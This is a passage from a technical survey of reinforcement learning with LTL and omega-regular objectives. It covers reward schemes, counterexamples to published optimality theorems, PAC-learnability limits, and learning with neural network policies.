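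Setting γ to 1 also stops the Q-table from converging. The state where p holds forever leads back to itself, so the two Q-values in the update cancel. Each update then adds r/C to the entry, where C counts the visits. The additions r, r/2, r/3 and so on have no finite sum, so the algorithm, which is supposed to run until the table converges, would never stop.

The reply would work if an episode ended after a fixed number n of rewards instead of a fixed number of steps, with another rule to stop runs that earn nothing. Left would then earn n rewards and right 0.9n on average.

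### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Hahn and colleagues aimed their original counterexamples at the method of Sadigh and colleagues, who had claimed a guarantee for tasks that some policy satisfies with probability 1. One uses a 2 × 2 grid. The agent starts in a corner and can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The agent must eventually stay forever in one of the two cells next to its starting cell, and never enter the cell diagonal to the start.

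An agent that goes once and then rests succeeds with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each neighbouring cell, and Sadigh and colleagues give each pair its own reward function. If the reward is for the cell in the agent's row, an agent that lands in the other neighbouring cell leaves and tries again, although it may then hit the diagonal cell. With either pair's reward, the agent succeeds with probability 2/3 when p is 0.5. The theorem of Sadigh and colleagues therefore fails even for tasks that some policy is certain to achieve.

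A Büchi automaton has no pairs to choose between, but the policy with the most reward can still satisfy the formula less often than another policy, as a second counterexample from Hahn and colleagues shows. Their task has a deterministic Büchi automaton, equal rewards for all accepting transitions and no penalties. One action satisfies the formula with probability 1, yet the policy with the highest average reward takes a different action that can violate it.

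### Ending the run at an accepting visit

Hahn and colleagues propose fixing this by adding one state to the product, a sink t that the agent can't leave. Every accepting transition now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent's only aim is to reach t.

A run with N accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᴺ. If N is infinite, this probability is 1, however far apart the transitions are. In the two-action example, choosing left leads to the sink with probability 1 and choosing right with probability 0.9, for any ζ between 0 and 1.

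A run that makes some accepting transitions and then fails also has a chance of reaching the sink, which raises its policy's probability of reaching the sink above its probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn and colleagues prove that the difference is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final set of states. The best policy for reaching the sink is therefore also the best for the formula if (1 − ζ)f is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. For example, if that gap is 0.05 and f is at most 100, any ζ above 0.9995 is large enough.

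The learner has no access to the gap or f, so it can't calculate a safe ζ. But if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works, because a policy is certain to reach the sink only if it is certain to keep making accepting transitions. This gives the guarantee that Sadigh and colleagues wanted, with no condition on the unknown transition probabilities.

In practice, a small ζ can still mislead a learner. Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state model in which one action leads down a chain of accepting transitions and then to failure, while the other leads to success. On a chain of 20 accepting transitions with ζ = 0.5, the failing action reaches the sink with probability 0.999999, which a Q-learner can't reliably distinguish from 1. With 20,000 episodes for each value of ζ, the learner treated the two actions as equally good when ζ was low, and the resulting mixed policy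 succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, its success rate jumped to 1.

Across 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, a model checker confirmed the maximum satisfaction probabilities that the learning algorithm had computed. In some of these models, no policy was certain to achieve the task. On a slippery frozen lake, for example, the best policy succeeded with probability 0.823.

### Discounting accepting visits

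The agent can get the same value without ending the run. Suppose the reward is 1 − γ_B for the first accepting visit, (1 − γ_B)γ_B for the second, (1 − γ_B)γ_B² for the third, and so on, with no discount for the steps in between. After N accepting visits, the total is 1 − γ_Bᴺ, which is the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ_B. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses this kind of discounting, where only accepting visits reduce the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per visit, left has a return of 100 and right has a return of 90.

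Leaving the other steps undiscounted creates a different problem. Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms that offer no rewards. Without discounting, the Q-learning equation only requires the rooms' values to be equal, so 0 and 1 are both solutions. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that if all Q-values start at 1, Q-learning may never lower them. With any discount factor below 1, the only solution is 0.

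Their own scheme therefore uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. Both factors must approach 1, but γ must do so much faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that under these conditions the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability. A run that fails makes only finitely many accepting visits, which add almost nothing to the value once γ_B is close to 1. Discounting between visits takes some value from a successful run, but this loss disappears when γ is much closer to 1 than γ_B is. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so beyond some threshold the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

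With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, left has a value of 0.98 and right 0.90, so the learner picks the correct action. These discount factors work only because left returns to an accepting state every three steps. They could fail if the left loop had 1,000 states, with p true in only one.

| Reward scheme | Left, 3-state loop | Left, 1,000-state loop | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
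| Ordinary discounting, γ = 0.99, r = 1 | 33 | 0.00004 | 90 |
| Probability of reaching the sink, any ζ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Discounting only accepting visits, 0.99, r = 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On the long loop, the agent again picks right with either pair of factors. The last row uses the factors from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, so even those would be unsafe for a patrol this long. To choose γ, a designer needs to know roughly how far apart the accepting visits can be. The sink and the scheme that discounts only accepting visits don't limit this gap, although a learner still waits a long time for each reward.

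One of their experiments has the same trade-off between a fast policy and a reliable one. On a 20-cell grid, a robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without touching an unsafe one. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The shortest path from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, but the learned policy took a longer path that succeeded with probability 1. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) later also added two discount factors to the sink method.

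### Can the parameters be chosen in advance?

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticize earlier work for mostly proving that suitable parameters exist without explaining how to choose them. Their scheme covers a family of rewards. The agent counts its accepting visits up to a cap K, and each visit gives a reward between 0 and an upper bound U that can depend on the count n. A step that gives a reward R discounts later rewards by a factor of 1 − R, and every other step discounts them by a factor of γ. When K is 0, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

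The counter allows early visits to give less reward than later ones. Shao and Kwiatkowska designed a grid where this matters. One row has a series of accepting states that are easy to reach but lead to a dead end. Another route leads to a random gate, and the agent can succeed only if the gate lets it through. If all accepting visits give the same reward, the easy row is attractive early in training. In their experiments, the reward rises in proportion to the counter, so the first few visits give little.

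They prove that a suitable U and γ exist for every task, and in a sketch of the proof they give formulas:

U = 1/C₁ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₁N + C₂)

Here C₁ is the expected number of accepting visits before a run reaches a point where it can no longer succeed. C₂ is the expected number of steps that are not accepting visits before a run settles where it will succeed. N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits once it has settled there. For the grid with the gate, C₁ and C₂ are at most about 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are enough.

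For an unknown environment, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose bounding C₁ and C₂ above by |S|/p_min and N by |S|, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With 100 states and a p_min of 0.1, these bounds give U = 0.001 and γ = 0.99999.

These bounds are too small for some environments. Suppose an agent must pass through ten doors in a row, each of which opens with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the start. If the start is an accepting state and the room behind the last door is a dead end, the agent visits the start 1,024 times on average before it gets stuck, but with 11 states, |S|/p_min is only 22. A general bound must account for a run of unlikely events, so it includes p_min to the power |S|. For the ten doors, |S|/p_min^|S| is 22,528, which is large enough but would make the rewards tiny.

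No single parameter setting makes these schemes preserve optimality, in the sense Alur and colleagues introduced in 2021, for every environment. The exception is where some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1 and the scheme doesn't discount the steps between accepting visits. Shao and Kwiatkowska list removing all assumptions about the environment as future work.

In practice, rough values of U and γ may be enough. Shao and Kwiatkowska's algorithm failed on the gate task with U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9 but worked with U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995. They calculated satisfaction probabilities with the model checker PRISM and averaged the results over 100 runs, which makes this comparison more direct than a plot of returns. The methods of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Hahn and colleagues converged more slowly on this task. A 2020 version of the accepting-frontier method did not converge to the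 best policy, which Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute to its lack of an optimality guarantee.

They also reduce the exploration needed by updating several Q-table entries after each move. The environment's response to a move doesn't depend on the automaton, so the agent can calculate what would have happened from every automaton state and learn from all these cases at once. On an 8 × 8 frozen lake, versions with this technique converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. On a larger office task, adding it to the counter cut the time to reach the best policy from 96.8 to 27.5 seconds. The extra updates speed up learning, but the method still needs a suitable U and γ.

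### Average reward instead of discounted reward

Instead of discounting rewards, the agent can maximise its average reward per step, which doesn't depend on when the rewards begin. But the policy with the most reward still may not be the one that satisfies the formula most often. If every accepting visit earns a reward, left averages 1/3 per step and right averages 0.9, so the agent chooses right.

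The sink method does work with average rewards. If the agent earns 1 per step in the sink and 0 everywhere else, its expected average reward equals the probability that it reaches the sink, because the steps before it gets there have no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives*, designed an average-reward translation for agents that learn in one continuous run, without resets, in environments where they can get from any state to any other. They report that it is more effective on their benchmarks than methods that rely on discounting. The method does not cover environments with traps, where one bad step could end the agent's learning. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards for continuing tasks.

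*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves the more general result that a reward machine, whose rewards can depend on a finite memory of the past, can translate any LTL objective into an average-reward objective while preserving optimality. It also shows that an agent can find an optimal policy in the limit by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. The algorithm keeps changing the discount factor, so the designer doesn't have to guess a safe one in advance. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how far the policy is from optimal after a given amount of training.

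*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, changes the logic instead of the reward. It builds time discounting into the meaning of the formula, partly because small changes in transition probabilities can greatly affect ordinary LTL objectives. If early success counts for more, a policy that rushes may be what the designer wants, but the agent is then solving a different task from the one in Theorem 4.3.

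### The accepting frontier as hidden memory

The method of Hasanbeig and colleagues has a second problem, which doesn't depend on γ. The reward depends on the accepting frontier, but the product state omits the frontier because, according to their Proposition 4.1, the automaton's state alone determines it.

A corridor with three cells, a – m – b, is enough to test the proposition. The robot must visit both ends infinitely often, so the formula is □◇a ∧ □◇b. One suitable automaton has three states, for having just read a, b, or neither. The state for a is in the accepting set F_a, and the state for b is in a different accepting set, F_b.

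| Robot's recent path | Automaton state at m | Frontier at m | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then m | neither | F_b | b |
| b, then m | neither | F_a | a |

The automaton is in the same state both times, but the frontier is different, so Proposition 4.1 is false for this automaton. The Q-table has only one set of entries for m, so under the final policy the robot goes the same way every time it reaches m. It keeps visiting the same end, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. A robot that remembers which end it visited last succeeds with probability 1, and so does one that picks a direction at random at m. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider only deterministic memoryless policies on the product, which rules out both.

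The proof's error concerns the order in which the automaton checks the parts of a formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues arrange the subformulas that begin with □ so that nested ones come in a fixed order, and they assume the automaton checks them one at a time. They argue that if a later accepting set has already left the frontier, its subformula must be nested inside the one the automaton is checking now, which would contradict the order. But □◇a and □◇b are not nested in each other. The robot can make progress on either first, and the order changes every time it turns round.

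The corridor contradicts Theorem 4.3, which assumes only that the formula can be satisfied in the environment. It is consistent with Theorem 4.2, which assumes that some deterministic memoryless policy on the product can succeed. No choice of reward r or discount factor would help, because none of the policies the algorithm searches succeeds.

The robot's formula in the grid experiments also requires infinitely many visits to two places, target 2 and the user, but with exact motion the learned policy satisfied it with probability 1. In an open grid, a robot can walk in a loop that passes both places, so it may never need to leave the same cell in two different directions. Random labels can also help, because they are part of the product state. The policy's success on this grid therefore doesn't contradict the failure in the corridor.

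The direct fix is to include the frontier in the state. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automata* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) extends the automaton with a record of the accepting sets it has visited. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai and colleagues, 2021) tracks the sets still to be visited in the product. In the corridor, m then becomes two states, "m, with a still to visit" and "m, with b still to visit", and the Q-table can hold a different action for each. With k accepting sets there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 frontiers, so two sets make the product at most 3 times as large, and five sets at most 31 times.

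An automaton with a single accepting set needs no frontier. Bozkurt and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Shao and Kwiatkowska all use this kind. An automaton with k accepting sets can be converted by making k copies of it and requiring the agent to visit the sets in a fixed order, moving to the next copy after each visit. With five sets, the automaton becomes 5 times larger, instead of 31 times larger with a frontier, but the agent earns a reward only once per round. Hasanbeig and colleagues object to single-set automata because they expect accepting states to be sparse and the state space to grow quickly for complex formulas.

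Shao and Kwiatkowska also leave part of the reward's memory, the counter of accepting visits, out of the Q-table. They argue that this is safe because the best policy doesn't depend on the counter, which changes only the size of the reward for a visit. The frontier, however, determines which place the robot should visit next, so leaving it out can mean that no available policy succeeds. Adding it back doesn't solve the discounting problem, which occurs in the left-and-right example even though that example has only one accepting set.

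## What can be guaranteed after a finite amount of experience?

Suppose a designer has avoided all of these problems, so that the product state includes everything the agent needs to remember and the discount factors are close enough to 1 for the environment. Q-learning then converges to the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, but training has to stop at some point. A PAC guarantee would give the number of samples N needed before stopping, for a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ.

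Yang and colleagues proved that for most LTL formulas no such number exists. They call a formula PAC-learnable if some algorithm has this guarantee in every finite MDP, with N polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. They proved that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, p ∧ ○p is finitary with H = 2, but ◇goal, □up and ◇□up, which describe the three classic control problems, are not.

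### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments with three states each. The agent starts in state g and has to reach state h, so the formula is ◇h. It can also end up in state q, and it can never leave h or q. In the first environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. In both environments, either action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p, and it can then try again.

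An agent that keeps choosing the right action reaches h with probability 1, and one that keeps choosing the wrong action never does. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. So if ε is below 0.5, no policy is within ε of optimal in both environments.

Until the agent leaves g for the first time, its experience is equally likely in either environment. If p is one in a million, the agent leaves g within 100,000 interactions with probability at most 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases it has to guess, and any way of guessing is right at most half the time in at least one of the environments. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a good policy with probability above 9.5% + 45.2%, or about 55%, whichever environment the agent is in.

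In general, the probability of failure in the worse environment is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

| p | Chance that 100,000 samples reveal an exit | Best success rate an algorithm can promise after 100,000 samples | Samples needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 2,302 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 82% | 230,000 |
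| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 55% | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 50% | 2.3 billion |

Every row has three states and two actions, so a rule that calculates N from ε, δ and these two counts gives the same N for every row. That N is too small once p is small enough. The theorem also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state on demand, so a better simulator wouldn't help.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to other formulas by changing the labels. For □◇user, the user is present in g and h but not in q. A run that ends in h then satisfies the formula and a run that ends in q violates it, so the agent faces the same problem as with ◇h. It sees the user at every step in g, but this gives it no information about where its actions will eventually lead. They show that every non-finitary formula has a sequence ending in a loop, and a fixed alternative ending that would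 change whether the formula is satisfied, however many times the loop has already repeated. The agent goes round this loop while it waits in g.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved a related result at the same time, in 2021. They showed that no PAC algorithm works for all safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens, by giving one formula on which every such algorithm fails. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each non-finitary formula separately, so a designer can't avoid it by choosing an easier non-finitary formula.

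### Do existing algorithms depend on p?

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, made by combining five reward schemes from Sadigh, Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues with three learning rules: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. They did not test the accepting-frontier method.

One task was ◇h in a three-state environment, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 training samples. In the other task, a robot had to reach a goal on a grid where some cells trapped it forever and each move from an ordinary cell failed with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For each setting, Yang and colleagues repeated the training until they could estimate precisely how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

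With more samples, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the rise came later for smaller p. They report similar results for the other algorithms and for the grid. They say the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially as p falls. The lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. But p shrinks by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential across the five settings.

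The tasks are small, and only the proof rules out a better algorithm. The experiments do show the difficulty in practice, because a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies or how far along that curve training has progressed.

### Why convergence in the limit is still possible

The theorem is consistent with the convergence results for Q-learning. For any fixed p above 0, the probability (1 − p)ᴺ of never seeing an exit goes to 0 as N grows, so the agent eventually learns which action leads to h. The time this takes can differ between environments, but a PAC guarantee requires a single N for all environments of the same size.

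The reward schemes that converge to the right policy generally need parameters that depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted objectives are PAC-learnable when the parameters are fixed. Even if they are, a nearly optimal policy for the discounted objective could have no chance of satisfying the formula. If the discount factor between accepting visits is 0.99999, the value Bozkurt and colleagues used, and p is one in a million, then always choosing the right action has a value of about 0.09 and always choosing the wrong one has a value of 0. Both policies are nearly optimal when ε is 0.1, although the first satisfies ◇h with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

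Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes existing LTL methods with optimality guarantees as highly sample-inefficient and presents a more efficient one. However, users can't determine when to stop training from greater efficiency alone.

### Knowing how long success takes

A designer who knows something about the environment can rule out the hardest cases. Fu and Topcu assume an upper bound T on what they call the ε-state value mixing time, the number of steps the best policy needs, from any starting state, for its chance of having reached an accepting end component to come within ε of its chance of ever reaching one.

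While building its model of the environment, Fu and Topcu's algorithm treats states it hasn't visited often enough as successes, which encourages it to explore them. The final policy may fall short of the best by up to 3ε. One ε comes from stopping at T steps and the other two from errors in the estimated model. Each estimated transition probability must be accurate to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states in the environment. Fu and Topcu note that the size of the automaton affects the computing time but doesn't directly affect the number of samples, although the formula can affect T.

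They tested the algorithm with T = 15 and δ = 0.05 on their eight-state example, where the best policy succeeds with probability 0.224. With total error limited to 0.01, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps, although it had already found the best policy by step 204,468. With the limit raised to 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps, and its policy's success probability was only 0.004 below the best.

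A bound on T is not enough by itself. Suppose an agent must stay in state g forever, where one action is safe and the other leads to a trap with probability one in a million. Under the best policy, the agent starts in an accepting end component, so T can be as small as 1. But an agent that has never seen the trap has no reason to prefer the safe action, and if it keeps choosing the risky one, it fails with probability 1. Fu and Topcu's proof avoids this by assuming that the learned model has exactly the same possible transitions as the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) lists knowledge of which transitions are possible among the requirements of Fu and Topcu's method.

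Fu and Topcu suggest that a user who doesn't know T could start with T = 1 and keep increasing it. However, an environment where the agent can never leave g looks the same for a long time as one where it leaves with probability one in a million, so the user can't tell from the data when T is large enough.

### A bound on the recurrence time

Perez and colleagues redefine T to also cover the trap. Once a policy is fixed, every run eventually enters a group of states that it can't leave and keeps visiting all of them. The *ε-recurrence time* of a policy is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state in such a group at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the longest ε-recurrence time of any deterministic memoryless policy on the product.

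T therefore depends on bad policies as well as good ones. In the example with the trap, the policy that always chooses the risky action has a recurrence time of about 3 million steps for ε = 0.05, because the agent usually takes that long to fall in. The recurrence time is about the same in the two three-state environments when p is one in a million, so N accounts for the rare transition through T.

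Their algorithm, ω-PAC, needs T and the numbers of states and actions, but not the list of possible transitions. It proceeds as follows:

1. It treats every state-action pair that it has tried fewer than k times as leading to certain success.
2. It calculates the best policy in this optimistic model.
3. It follows that policy for T steps from the initial state and updates its counts.
4. It stops when it has tried every action at least k times in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

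The theorem sets

k = ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²), where ε′ = ε/(|S|T) and δ′ = δ/(|S||A|)

rounded up, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the product. The final policy is then within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε below the best is at most of the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

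These numbers are large even for small problems. In one experiment by Perez and colleagues, a robot had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. The formula for k gives about 71 million tries for each state-action pair, or 3.4 billion if the agent has to try all 48 pairs that often. Even then, the policy is guaranteed only to be within 0.3 of the best. The algorithm took about 40 minutes in simulation. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, suggested that a much smaller k is usually enough.

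If a user doesn't know T but does know the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For 10 states, a p_min of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 740 billion steps. It has to allow for a run of unlikely events, as in the example of the ten doors. Since the number of samples grows with the cube of T, the bound shows that a finite N exists but gives no practical plan for training.

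### Reporting the precision the data support

Instead of guaranteeing a chosen precision ε, an algorithm can report how precise its answer is when it stops. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) does this for formulas of the form ◇goal. Its algorithm needs a lower bound on p_min. Whenever the user stops it, it returns an interval that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. In the worst case, this is the uninformative interval from 0 to 1.

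Suppose an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and in five tries the agent has reached the goal once and the dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 0.48 from each observed frequency. This gives a lower bound of 0.32 on the probability of the dead end, and so an upper bound of 0.68 on the probability of reaching the goal. After 500 tries, the bounds on the probability of reaching the goal would be roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

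The algorithm uses p_min to decide whether the agent is stuck in a group of states. If the group has an exit, each try of the action that can lead out succeeds with probability at least p_min, so the probability that n tries all fail is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this bound down to 0.1, six tries are enough when p_min is 1/3, but 2.3 million are needed when p_min is one in a million.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, 11 MDPs and five two-player games. When the algorithm was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six problems and still had width 1 on five. They then also gave it the number of different states each action can lead to, so it no longer had to allow for an unseen outcome once every possible outcome of an action had occurred. The interval was then narrower than 0.1 on all 16 problems and narrower than 0.01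 on 15. On one MDP with 956 states, the width fell from 1 to 0.

They also prove that the algorithm can reach any chosen ε if it runs enough simulations between updates, but they call this number infeasibly large. Brázdil and colleagues' 2014 method, an earlier one with such a guarantee, would need about 10^2675 steps before its first update on a benchmark with seven states.

### Discounting the formula itself

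In discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues give each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1, and a run's value is a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. If p first becomes true at step n, discounted ◇p has the value λⁿ. If p first becomes false at step n, discounted □p has the value 1 − λⁿ. Negation subtracts the value from 1, and conjunction takes the smaller of two values.

The first T steps determine the value of such a formula to within ε if T ≥ log ε / log λ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, 459 steps are enough. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every discounted LTL formula. The algorithm runs for T steps, records every label, and receives the formula's value as a reward at the end. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with T. Their definition of PAC allows this because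 it doesn't require N to be polynomial, while the definition used by Yang and colleagues does.

Discounting removes the difficulty with ◇h by making the two actions almost equally good. With λ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, the right action has a value of about 0.0001 and the wrong one has a value of 0, so a learner with any reasonable tolerance may choose either.

Discounting also changes the meaning of other formulas. No run satisfies □p ∧ ◇¬p in ordinary LTL, because p can't always hold and also fail at some point. But with λ = 0.99, a run in which p holds for 69 steps and then fails scores about 0.5, the highest possible value. The best policy may need infinite memory if the operators have different discount factors. If they share one, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly as a discounted return, so standard reinforcement learning applies. The discount schemes of Bozkurt and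 colleagues instead keep the ordinary meaning of LTL in the limit, so they can't have a PAC guarantee for it.

### Formulas with deadlines

A designer can keep true-or-false formulas and still get a PAC guarantee by giving every eventually, always and until operator a deadline. For example, ◇[5,18] p means that p holds at some point between 5 and 18 steps from now. If time advances in whole steps, this is shorthand for a finite LTL formula that is true if p holds after 5 steps, or after 6, and so on up to 18.

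The last step that can matter, d, follows from the structure of the formula:

- d(p) = 0
- d(¬φ) = d(φ)
- d(φ ∧ ψ) = the larger of d(φ) and d(ψ)
- d(○φ) = 1 + d(φ)
- d(◇[a,b] φ) = d(□[a,b] φ) = b + d(φ)
- d(φ U[a,b] ψ) = at most b + the larger of d(φ) and d(ψ)

Each rule adds a finite number, so d is finite whenever every interval is finite. The formula □[0,20] ◇[0,5] user requires the user to appear within five steps of every moment up to step 20, so d is 25. Steps 0 to 25 determine whether a run satisfies it, so the formula is finitary with H = 26. Yang and colleagues classify Bounded LTL, a logic with time-limited operators, as finitary for the same reason.

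To prove that finitary formulas are PAC-learnable, Yang and colleagues combine the environment with a finite automaton that reads the first H labels, and reward the agent with 1 if the automaton accepts them. No discounting is necessary because the task ends after H steps. A known algorithm for tasks of fixed length then needs a number of samples of the order of

(|S|·D·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·D²·|A|·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

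where |S| is the number of states in the environment, D is the number of states in the automaton, and the expression leaves out constants and other logarithmic factors. It contains no transition probabilities. D can be very large, however, because in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula, and writing out a deadline of 100 steps in plain LTL can take 100 terms.

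The choice of deadline determines how useful the guarantee is. In the three-state environments with p at one in a million, even the best policy reaches h within 100 steps with probability about 0.0001. The wrong action is therefore almost as good as the right one, and an algorithm can meet its guarantee without learning which action is right. With a deadline of 10 million steps, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.99995, and the bound on N becomes large enough for the agent to discover the right action.

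Logics for finite runs need the same care. Alur and colleagues point out that if a task stops at a fixed horizon and the formula is evaluated on the finite run, □◇p and ◇□p both mean that p holds at the last step. Time intervals let the designer say how often p must hold before then. But a single operator without a deadline is enough to lose the guarantee. For example, □◇[0,5] user is not finitary, because it requires the user to appear at least once in every six consecutive steps forever.

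## How can the satisfaction probability of a neural network policy be checked?

The PAC guarantees and the convergence results for Q-learning both assume finitely many states and actions. A rover's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no table can list them all, and the rover will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. Designers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights that estimates the Q-value of a given state and action.

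### What is lost without the table

Updating a table changes one entry, while updating a network's weights also changes its estimates for many other states. This lets the network estimate values for states the agent has never visited, but it also invalidates the convergence proof for Q-learning, because an update that improves one estimate can make others worse. In some cases the estimates diverge. If the actions are also continuous, the agent can't compare them one by one, so it needs a second network to choose an action.

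Infinite state spaces would cause another problem even if the network's estimates were perfect, because the proofs that connect rewards to LTL formulas rely on a property of finite Markov chains. A run of a finite Markov chain eventually stays in one group of states and visits all of them infinitely often.

In a finite Markov chain, if a set of states can be reached from every state, the chain visits that set infinitely often with probability 1. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives an example of an infinite chain where this fails. A gambler wins or loses $1 on each coin toss and can borrow without limit. The coin is fair except while he is in debt, when it favours the casino. Suppose he wins 45% of tosses while in debt. He then gets back to zero with probability 0.82 from a debt of $1, and with probability 0.018 from a debt of $20. He always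 has some chance of getting out of debt, but the probability that he is solvent infinitely often is 0, because he eventually falls into a debt from which he never recovers.

Shao assumes a finite MDP because, in a continuous space, a run may need infinitely many steps to reach a group of states it can't leave, so an agent can't draw conclusions about infinite runs from the finite ones it explores. In a thesis that went online in 2026, Shao describes guarantees for learning LTL objectives in continuous state and action spaces as an open problem. Newer work addresses the narrower question of how to prove that a finished policy satisfies a formula in an infinite state space.

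### One network for each automaton state

Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, extend the accepting-frontier method to continuous environments. Because the automaton is finite, they can train a separate network for each of its states. For ◇(a ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇c)), the automaton has four states, and the network for the initial state only has to learn to reach a. They also tried a single network that took the automaton state as an extra input, but it performed poorly. They think it treated some automaton states as more alike than they were.

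When the states are continuous but there are few actions, the agent collects experience, restarting whenever it earns a reward or goes too long without one. It then trains a network for each automaton state on this experience, starting with the accepting states and working backwards. If an action moves the automaton from q₁ to q₂, the network for q₁ learns from the highest value that the network for q₂ gives for the new state.

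For continuous actions, each automaton state has an actor network that picks the action and a critic network that estimates that action's Q-value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. Each actor and critic has a slowly changing copy, which provides steadier targets for training. The largest rover task has 13 automaton states, so it needs 52 networks.

According to the main theorem, there is a discount factor close enough to 1 for which the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. The theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate such a discount factor. The 2019 version lacked this condition on the discount factor. The discount now applies only at steps that earn a reward.

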